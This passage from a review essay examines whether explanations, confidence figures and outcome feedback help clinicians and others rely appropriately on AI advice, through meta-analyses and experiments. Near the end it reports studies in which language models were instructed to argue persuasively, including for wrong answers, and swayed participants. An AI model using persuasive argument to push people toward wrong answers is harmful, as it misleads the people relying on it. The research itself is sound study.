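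For the man with the spot on his lung, this would mean replacing "biopsy" on the screen with something like "look for an earlier scan and compare the size". If an earlier scan showed that the spot had since doubled in size, the clinician could tell him that it was growing fast and that growth suggests cancer. He would have a reason he could understand and question, and neither of them would need to know how the model chose its suggestion.

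This proposal meets Holm's argument better than a heat map would, because it provides reasons for the treatment. But even a good explanation of a decision covers only the evidence that people collected. If the sepsis system regularly failed to suggest the right test for some group of patients, each of their diagnoses could still come with a sensible explanation. The hospital could find the omission only by comparing outcomes across patients, so the opaque part of the process needs just as much validation as before.

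Some models are useful precisely because they detect something that no ordinary test can confirm in time. A hospital that followed the proposal and allowed only independently explainable decisions would have to give up that benefit. Whether it should is again a moral question.

### Rules that a computer can check

Another way to avoid the choice is to have a program check a system's reasoning. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the usual path to trust, "explain, understand, trust", with its own, "formalize, validate, trust". Developers write the decision rules in a restricted programming language and label each piece of evidence with its purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and how scientists obtained it. They then state what kinds of evidence a rule may use, and a program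 checks that every rule complies, whether or not a person can follow each step.

In their example, a program searches a person's genome for variants that might cause disease. Its rules select 55 of about 5.6 million variants. The program checks each variant against the rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies determines whether the variant is selected or rejected. In a condensed trace for one variant, thirteen rules don't apply, and the fourteenth selects it because of how it was inherited. The thirteen included rules that reject variants for reasons such as poor data quality or being common in the population, and rules that select them for reasons such as lying on the X chromosome. If a developer changed a rule so that it used a measure of the whole gene but was described as using evidence about the single variant, the program would reject the rule before processing anyone's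 data.

The checks are valuable because they test whether a decision rests on the right kind of evidence, which accuracy tests leave out. A similar check could enforce a rule that biopsy advice must never depend on the make of the scanner. However, "validate" here is close to what engineers call verification, and someone still has to find out whether the 55 variants include the harmful ones. The demonstration also used a benchmark dataset rather than a working clinic.

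The method also needs written rules to check, and a neural network that reads scans has none. A developer would first have to extract rules from the network, and these might not match how it works. The genetic example is easy to follow step by step, as Bouzinier and colleagues intended, so it doesn't test whether people should trust checked rules they can't follow.

### Where explanation runs out

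Some trust may be unavoidable even with perfect goodwill on all sides. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue for this with a mathematical model of explaining. The explainer knows $N_R$ concepts, including the one to be explained, and shares $N_K$ of them with the listener, but doesn't know which. An explanation succeeds when the explainer hits on a shared concept and connects it to the new one. If every concept links to every other, the expected number of attempts is

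$$E(T)=\frac{N_R}{N_K+1}.$$

With 1,000 concepts, that comes to 100 attempts if the two share 9 of them and 10 attempts if they share 99.

Looking for a shared concept takes time, and each failed attempt suggests that the two people may share few concepts. Suppose there are 100 concepts to try, and both people think they are equally likely to share 20 of them or none. The first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. After ten failures, the chance that the next one will work is about 2 per cent. If the time for another attempt is worth more than 2 per cent of the value of the explanation, they should stop, even though they may in fact share 20 concepts. An explanation can therefore fail between people who are honest, rational and keen to understand each other, especially when there is little time to search, as with a clinician who has sixty scans to read.

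Truong and colleagues don't welcome this result. They call trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a conclusion on trust can't adapt it to a new situation or pass it on properly. They also worry that people will trust language models because of superficial explanations and then stop asking for better ones.

The model describes teaching someone an unfamiliar concept. A clinician who asks why a system advised a biopsy instead of another scan may need to learn much less, so explanation is possible more often than the formula might suggest. When it isn't possible, the model shows only that she must either trust the advice or do without it. To decide which systems deserve her trust, she needs evidence of how well they work.

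Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that a person could learn when to rely on an opaque system through long experience with it. Writing mainly about military uses, Wood proposes that people at first treat such systems as handlers treat working dogs. A handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning, but learns by training with the dog what it does well and when it becomes unreliable, and remains responsible for what it does. Wood also separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A weapon that reliably hits its targets may warrant trust in its performance, but not moral trust if it takes no account of civilians nearby.

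Working with a system for years probably teaches people things that no report contains, but clinicians may find it harder to learn this way than dog handlers do. A handler usually sees within moments whether the dog has done what it was asked, and works with the same dog every day. A clinician who accepts an AI's advice not to biopsy may wait a year to learn whether it was right, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model.

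## Whether explanations help people rely on AI when they should

A clinician who can't learn from experience when a model tends to be wrong might hope that an explanation will show her whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Many researchers have tested this by giving some people advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. On average the explanation adds little, but it has helped a great deal in a few tasks. Researchers disagree about what those tasks have in common.

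### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare scores as different as diagnostic accuracy and errors in price estimates, they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

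$$g=\frac{\text{average of the pair}-\text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

People with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g=-0.23$, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options ($g=-0.27$), as a clinician does with biopsy advice. In tasks such as writing a text, the pair did slightly better than either alone, though that result could be due to chance.

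Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to any of this. This is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds, because the experiments with and without explanations also had different tasks, participants and models. The results varied far more than chance would produce, so explanations could have helped in some experiments and done harm in others.

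*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis, provides a more direct comparison. People who received explained advice did clearly better than people who had no help, in a comparison covering 4,589 participants. They did only slightly better than people who received advice without explanations, in a comparison covering 7,706. The gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in design or reporting that could distort a result, so the true benefit is probably smaller than the reported average.

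The kind of explanation made no significant difference either. In a shorter conference version, Haag (2025) had set out to compare explanations based on feature scores, counterfactuals and similar cases, which researchers often treat as competing approaches. An average across tasks could still hide a real difference if each kind suits a different task.

Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. They found that only 10 described experiments where participants were told whether their answers were right, and that explanations were associated with better results mainly in those 10.

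### Trust can move either way

Explanations seem to be associated with slightly higher trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20. They call it both "moderate" and "weak", but "weak" is more accurate, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. A positive correlation also can't show whether people came to trust good systems more or trusted all systems more.

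*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) studied 139 people with some knowledge of cybersecurity as they decided, with an AI's help, which internet domains to block as malicious. Those who had used the AI with explanations reported trusting it less. Their comments suggest that they had their own criteria for a suspicious domain, and that seeing the AI's cutoff made them doubt it.

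Performance did not improve when people trusted the AI less, so there is no sign that they doubted it in the right cases. If its criteria really were worse than their own, lower trust should have helped them catch more of its mistakes. The explanations did not make the work feel harder, though.

### Puzzles and law-school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested what an explanation adds by comparing each person's answers before and after seeing it. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They then saw an explanation, either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map, and could change their answer again. The students earned money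 for every correct answer.

| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The advice made the students more accurate without making them more confident. The explanation raised their confidence but did not improve their accuracy or help them tell good advice from bad. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 33.7 per cent of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8 to 62.0 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

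The sample of 27 people was small, and Cohen and colleagues did not calculate beforehand how many they would need. The order of events may also have reduced the explanation's effect, since students who had just answered the same puzzle twice might not have wanted to change their minds again.

A second experiment avoided that problem by giving each student only one kind of help. It had five groups of 20, and each student solved ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. Students working alone got 24.6 per cent right. The four groups with AI help scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences among them, so nearly all the improvement again came from the advice itself.

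The groups may have differed in how well they caught mistakes. Error recovery, the share of wrong advice that people replaced with the right answer, was 16.2 per cent (13 of 80) with written reasons and 37.5 per cent (30 of 80) when students saw a probability for each possible answer. A difference that large would matter in a hospital. But the test across all four groups just missed the usual threshold for significance ($p=0.055$), and each group had only 20 people, so the experiment doesn't show whether written reasons made the AI's errors harder to catch.

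The third experiment used logic questions from the American law-school admission test. It had 80 students in four groups, and the AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Help | Correct answers | Right advice followed | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's reasons | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
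| With a language model's reasons | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the language model's reasons followed more of its good advice and rejected more of its bad advice, and their accuracy was well above the AI's own 60 per cent. This is about as good a result as explanations have had, though the students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The gain in accuracy is secure, but the gain in correcting the AI's errors is less certain because the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. No group worked without the AI, so nobody knows whether students did better with it than they would have done alone.

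Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons worked on the law questions and not on the puzzles because a verbal argument suits a verbal problem, whereas a reader has to translate a paragraph about shapes back into shapes. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasons for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the law questions, so the second set may have been better. The experiments can't separate these two explanations.

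### Following more without choosing better

The random highlights on hotel reviews raised people's scores by leading them to follow a fairly accurate model more often. Two recent experiments suggest that sensible explanations often work in much the same way.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw reasons, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. There were eight groups of 40, each judging 20 cases.

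None of the explanation styles changed accuracy significantly ($p=0.44$). People followed the AI more often when they read neutral reasons than when they saw the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive reasons had less effect, perhaps because readers noticed the attempt to persuade them. People also took much longer to answer after reading these reasons.

Marusich and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, to see why following its advice more often had not made people more accurate. When people saw only the AI's prediction, they followed right advice noticeably more often than wrong advice. When they also saw reasons, they followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong advice. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so its result still needs to be confirmed. The result is more worrying because participants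 were told after every case whether they had been right, yet still didn't learn to discount the reasons.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used a task closer to ordinary life. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was correct on 75 per cent of the listings. The AI had also judged each car from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw the two partial verdicts, written reasons, or both.

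People who saw everything made the right decision 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for people who saw only the overall verdict. They followed right advice more often (77.4 per cent of the time, against 67.8) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent, against 43.8).

The published figures show that little of the improvement came from better judgement. The advice was right three times in four, as in the example of Anna, Ben and Clara, so the same formula gives the expected accuracy of following it at random.

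| | Advice followed | Accuracy if followed at random | Actual accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 64.9% | 57.5% | 61.8% | 4.3 points |
| Partial verdicts and reasons | 74.1% | 62.1% | 66.9% | 4.8 points |

Following the AI more often accounts for 4.6 of the 5.1 points participants gained. They would have reached 75 per cent by ignoring the cars and copying the AI.

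Showing people the AI's partial verdicts affected their decisions only when those verdicts agreed. On those cars, people overrode 25.0 per cent of the wrong advice when they saw the partial verdicts, compared with 37.5 per cent when they didn't. When the photographs and the specifications led to different verdicts, which might have served as a warning, people behaved almost exactly as if they hadn't been told. The AI was no more likely to be right when its partial verdicts agreed, because the researchers had picked the cars so that it was right 75 per cent of the time in either case. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. A clinician who sees that an AI's reading of the scan and its reading of the notes both favour a biopsy might feel that she has two separate opinions, although the second adds little to the first.

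### Explanations that a reader can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* offers a simple account of this mixed record. They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, but knowing this is rarely enough to tell whether the answer is right.

In their favourite example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to say whether that is true. To check the answer alone, she would have to solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its path, she can trace it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems like this, where finding a solution takes very long but checking one is quick. An AI that is often wrong about mazes could still be useful, because its mistakes would be easy to spot.

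The check has limits even here. A path that crosses a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but there may still be another way out. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a path to one would hardly help, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing paths to all three would help.

Highlighting text in a source can let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a reliable encyclopedia, the highlighted text is enough to confirm the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the film's special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the rest of the review is negative.

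For most real decisions, then, an explanation can at best help a reader notice a bad reason, as when a heat map highlights something outside the lung. But a reason that sounds fine can reassure her when the AI is wrong, and one that sounds absurd can lead her to reject a correct answer. Even when she suspects a mistake, she still has to work out the right answer from the beginning. When the outcome depends partly on chance, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, no explanation could confirm the prediction.

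To support the thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier studies. In five, they judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's confidence instead of an explanation.

The split is striking, but the two people who proposed the thesis also decided which explanations counted as checkable, already knowing the results. The law-school questions show why this matters. The list puts written reasons for logic questions, from an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, among the explanations that can't be checked. When Cohen and colleagues reused the expert's reasons from that experiment, the reasons helped only a little, but a language model's reasons for the same kind of question helped a lot. The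 thesis could never fail if the model's reasons were classed as checkable because they helped, even though a reader can compare each step with the passage. A fair test would measure checkability separately, for instance by timing how long people need to establish whether an answer is right, before looking at their decisions.

Guo and colleagues object to the thesis itself. They argue that checking is what matters only if an explanation works by directly revealing the truth about the case. An explanation may also work by helping someone make better use of information she already has. For example, a statement that a model is often unreliable is the same for every patient and can't confirm or refute any single piece of advice, but it may lead a clinician to give more weight to what she knows about the patient in front of her.

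This could even help a pair do better than either member alone. As an invented example, suppose a hospital has 100 scans, half from a new scanner and half from an old one.

| | New scanner (50) | Old scanner (50) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Clinician alone | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Model on new scans, clinician on old | 45 | 40 | 85 |

If an explanation shows the clinician when a scan comes from the old machine, and she knows that the model does badly on those scans, she can get 85 right. She does this by learning when to use the model's answer and when to use her own, without verifying any of the answers.

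This refutes the claim that explanations are useful only when they allow checking. It is weaker evidence against a narrower claim, that explanations which don't allow checking rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. Fok and Weld accept that people can do well by knowing where a machine tends to fail, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, but they doubt that explanations often supply such knowledge. Guo and colleagues show that an explanation could, but the gains in the experiments they reanalysed were over advice without explanations. Even with heat maps, people judged the hotel reviews far less accurately than the model did alone.

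Fok and Weld also conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person check the AI's answer. This is clearly true for a maze, because a valid path works whether or not the AI found the exit that way. It is much harder to accept for a biopsy, because the clinician can confirm that the spot has a ragged edge but not that the man has cancer. She has to judge partly by whether the model used good evidence, and an unfaithful explanation would mislead her about what evidence it used.

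### When a pair beats both its members

The arithmetic of beating both members is simple, and it explains why getting people to follow advice can take them only so far. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record each decision as three digits, in the same order as the counts used earlier for appropriate reliance: the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Let $p_{101}$ be the share of cases in which the person was right, the advice was wrong and the final answer was right, and so on. The final answer is right in a share $p_{001}+p_{011}+p_{101}+p_{111}$ of cases, and the machine in $p_{010}+p_{011}+p_{110}+p_{111}$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

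$$(p_{001}+p_{101})-(p_{010}+p_{110}),$$

and the same subtraction for the person working alone leaves

$$(p_{001}+p_{011})-(p_{100}+p_{110}).$$

The pair beats both when both differences are above zero. If the person always keeps an answer that the machine agrees with, then with two possible answers $p_{001}$ and $p_{110}$ are zero, and the conditions shrink to

$$p_{101}>p_{010} \quad\text{and}\quad p_{011}>p_{100}.$$

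Campagner and colleagues give two conditions for a person with AI advice to be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The first, Human Correction, is that when the AI disagrees and the person keeps her own answer, she is right more often than wrong. The second, Algorithmic Correction, is that when she switches to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first needs checking, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

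Someone who follows every piece of advice never holds out, so both sides of the first condition are zero and she ties with the machine. Following advice more often can make a weak decision-maker as accurate as the machine, but not more accurate. Of the three imaginary judges in the earlier example, Ben held out rightly ten times and wrongly five times, so he got five more cases right than the machine. Clara held out rightly fifteen times and wrongly fifteen times, so she got the same number right as the machine.

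Even an AI that is usually wrong can improve people's decisions. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations let people see at once when it is right. Someone who is 80 per cent accurate alone would accept its correct answers and work out the rest herself, which would raise her accuracy to $0.1+0.9\times0.8=0.82$, or 82 per cent.

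The first condition also lets us compare the recent experiments on one scale. The number of final answers that were right despite wrong advice, minus the number that were wrong despite right advice, equals how far people scored above or below the AI.

| Per 100 decisions | AI alone | Wrong advice put right | Right advice lost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, overall verdict only | 75 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 61.8 |
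| Used cars, partial verdicts and reasons | 75 | 8.9 | 17.0 | 66.9 |
| Puzzles, written reasons | 60 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 57.0 |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 60 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 60.5 |
| Law questions, advice alone | 60 | 11.0 | 22.5 | 48.5 |
| Law questions, language model's reasons | 60 | 19.0 | 6.5 | 72.5 |

(The first row is off by a tenth of a point because of rounding.) On the used cars, the fuller display helped only by reducing how much good advice people failed to use. On the law questions, the written reasons improved both columns, and the person and AI together did much better than the AI alone.

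Campagner and colleagues then looked at seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and decided again. The studies tested advice rather than explanations, and five of them used a simulated AI.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% |
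| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% |

The pair beat both members in the last three, the only ones in which the clinicians alone were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their much larger collection. Pairs did better than their stronger member when that was the person ($g=0.46$) and worse when it was the AI ($g=-0.54$). In one set of experiments they describe, the AI was 73 per cent accurate at two tasks. People identifying birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews improved from 55 to 69 per cent, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to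 trust themselves.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the failures came from clinicians rejecting good advice, rather than from the "dominance trap" the researchers describe, in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. In the study of bleeding, clinicians who disagreed with the AI kept their answer in 410 of the 485 cases where they were right (85 per cent) and in 649 of the 1,025 where they were wrong (63 per cent). So they could tell the difference to some extent, and they rarely gave up a correct diagnosis. The pair failed because the clinicians turned down too much good advice, and a better AI gives them more good advice to turn down. The other three failures look much the same. In the study of growths in the bowel, where the pair succeeded, the clinicians gave up correct answers more readily, keeping 64 per cent of them, but they refused only 23 per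 cent of the good advice.

Clinicians like those in the bleeding study would gain from almost anything that made them follow the AI more, even an explanation with no content. To do better than the AI, they would need to know which advice to refuse. A simple rule can sometimes make that choice. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tried one that used only the AI's probabilities and no explanation. It accepted the AI's answer if its probability was well above the runner-up's, and otherwise kept the student's. The rule would have scored 69.5 per cent, compared with 60 for the AI alone and at most 60.5 for any group of students. The researchers calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so the rule still needs a trial with new participants.

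## Telling users how well a system performs

A rule like that one requires a figure for how likely the AI is to be right, and clinicians rarely have a figure they can use. A hospital might commission an excellent validation study of its biopsy model and then leave the report with the purchasing department. A clinician who had never heard of the study would have no more reason to follow the model's advice than before. She would trust the model just as much if it had performed badly in the study and the hospital had kept it. Validation can justify her trust only once she learns the result in a form she can apply to her patients.

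Telling users how well a system performs is a kind of transparency, but unlike a heat map, it doesn't explain any single output. *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) argues that physicians mainly need help judging how far to rely on each piece of advice. It proposes calibrated confidence scores, relevant past cases, and alerts when a patient is unlike those the model was built on.

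### A model that is worse for some patients

In an invented example, a hospital checks the biopsy model's advice for 1,000 past patients and finds that it was right for 900. One hundred of the patients had emphysema, a lung disease that makes scans harder to read. The advice was right for 60 of them and for 840 of the 900 patients without emphysema. A clinician is now looking at the scan of a new patient with emphysema.

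| Form of disclosure | What she sees | What it tells her about this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Right for 90% of patients | Nothing about emphysema, so she will probably expect too much |
| A probability for each case | 90% sure, or perhaps 60% | A warning only if the model's confidence falls for such scans |
| Similar past cases | Right for 60 of 100 patients with emphysema | The advice is only a little better than tossing a coin |
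| Outcome feedback | Whether earlier advice turned out to be right | The pattern, once she has seen enough such patients and noticed what they share |
| Certification | An independent body found the model at least 85% accurate | That somebody checked the overall figure |

If she is right about 75 per cent of emphysema patients without the system, she should rely on her own judgement for those patients. The system's overall accuracy figure would lead her to follow its advice instead.

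A model's stated probability can mislead a user even if it is well calibrated across all patients. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence for every patient and is right for 900 of 1,000. It is well calibrated by the usual test, but if it is right for only 60% of patients with emphysema, its stated confidence is 30 points too high for them.

Figures for similar cases depend on what counts as similar. If the hospital grouped patients by age, and one in five of the oldest had emphysema, the figure for that group would be about 87 per cent, which would almost hide the problem. Narrow groups may contain too few cases to give a reliable figure. If the system had been right about 6 of only 10 past emphysema patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent.

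Feedback is slow. She would meet about five patients with emphysema among her next 50, and the model would have a one in three chance of making at most one mistake on those five. She would also need to learn the true diagnosis of each, including those who never had a biopsy.

### Guessing incomes

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these forms in a study of 272 American adults. Participants saw facts about a person in California, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did 10 practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus. The AI was right on 80 per cent of them.

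The researchers trained a second model on the AI's mistakes, and it sorted people into groups by their characteristics. For each person, the screen showed the AI's overall accuracy and how often it had been right about people in the same group.

| What participants received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
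| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, and they also slightly exceeded the AI's own accuracy of 80 per cent. Stating the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed its advice by about a third, whether the advice was right or wrong. A similar statement had helped with the fake hotel reviews, where people could gain by following the model almost blindly. People judging incomes were nearly as accurate as the AI, so they needed to know when to follow it.

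The gains were small, about one extra correct answer in 40. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately rather than randomly assigning people to it, and a test across all five groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases, which the researchers chose so that the figures on the screen were suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. When the figures were low, showing accuracy on similar people cut the odds of following the wrong advice by 45 per cent compared with showing only the prediction, and showing confidence cut them by 39 per cent. When the figures were misleadingly high, showing accuracy on similar people nearly doubled the odds, and showing confidence nearly tripled them.

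*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for physicians by a team including all four original researchers, recommends giving doctors figures for similar cases. It describes these figures as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support that. In those cases, people shown the figures would have done better with the prediction alone. They followed the wrong advice somewhat less often than people who saw the AI's confidence, but the difference was not significant.

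The article is right that people made better decisions without feeling that they understood the AI better. Participants rated their confidence that they knew how the AI made its suggestions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the groups did not differ significantly. This fits the idea that performance figures and explanations have different effects. The article also suggests that people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure rather than explanation. The study could not test this, because all participants found out after every case whether they had been right.

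### Confidence that misleads

An experiment with logic puzzles shows that the effect of stating an AI's confidence depends greatly on whether that confidence is justified. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, with its confidence given as high, medium or low, after which they could change their answer. The advice was right for half the puzzles.

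On eight puzzles, the AI showed high confidence when its answer was right and low confidence when it was wrong. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles the researchers reversed this pairing, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People accepted wrong advice given with high confidence, and when the AI gave the right answer with low confidence, those who had been wrong usually kept their own answer.

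These were two kinds of case, though, not two kinds of system. A perfectly calibrated AI that is 90 per cent sure will still be wrong one time in ten, and the researchers would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their result shows the effect of misleading confidence in a particular case, which even a well-calibrated system cannot avoid altogether. Probabilities also gave the highest rate of error recovery on the visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues used, though the difference was not significant.

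Describing an AI's weak spots in words has had mixed results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that telling people where an AI tended to fail made them more accurate in two of three tasks. Part of the gain came from cases the descriptions did not cover, because people who knew where the AI was weak relied on it more everywhere else. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which had people look for an AI's faults, concludes that emphasizing weaknesses can make users underestimate the system and rely on it too little.

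### Learning from results

Outcome feedback, telling people the right answer after each case, could in principle teach them how well a system performs without any figures. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyses Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 studies.

When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g=-0.31$, 95 per cent credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the two together tended to do better than either alone ($g=0.30$, −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

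The reanalysis can't show that feedback caused the improvement, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. It compares different experiments, and researchers may tend to provide feedback in tasks that suit people better. The direction of the pattern stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, but they could adjust only for recorded features. The result for feedback with explanations rests on 24 of the 370 measurements.

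*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) varied both explanations and feedback and found no such combined effect. In the experiment, 1,511 people estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They made their estimates alone, then revised them after seeing an AI's. Participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, and to see either no explanation or a chart of the features that mattered most, in general or for each couple.

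Feedback moved people's estimates closer to the AI's, while explanations had no reliable effect. Neither appeared to make the other more useful. Feedback improved accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was statistically significant in just one of the experiment's two rounds, partly because feedback also provoked extreme reactions. People went past the AI's estimate in 21 per cent of cases with feedback and 8 per cent without, and moved away from it in 7 per cent of cases with feedback and 3 per cent without. A single result is weak evidence about a probability, since a couple with a 70 per cent chance of wanting to meet again may still not want to.

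Feedback matters more when an AI is consistently wrong and argues well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about physics, probability and logic with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the early conversations, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. With feedback, people came to accept the answers of the model that had been right 67 per cent of the time and those of the model that had been wrong 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so people could not tell the two models apart from the conversations alone.

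Feedback on the model's errors did not fully protect students from being swayed by it. In the first experiment, the model produced arguments for four wrong answers in a row, and students learned each time that the answer was wrong. It then produced an argument against the answer each student was least sure of, and 61 per cent switched. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

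### Physicians and a false label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors' experience of judging treatments helps them learn from results. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

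The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered. In the second, which had 118 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they were treated.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working treatment: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
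| Working treatment: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless treatment: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless treatment: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' decisions made the false labels look true. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65 per cent of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" would recover, compared with 48 per cent of the others, because fewer of the others received a treatment that worked. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients across the two labels.

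In the second experiment, physicians left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, which is a small group for judging what happens without the treatment. But the small group can't fully explain their ratings, because they left about 19 of the other patients untreated and still rated the useless treatment at 47 for those patients.

Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and think most of them probably assumed somebody had. Deferring to a system believed to be tested is reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar and there is no other information about the patient. No group worked without labels or with a warning that the AI was experimental, so the experiments can't show how much a warning would have helped. The effect may not be specific to AI, because the same researchers had found it among lay people without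 saying that the labels came from an AI.

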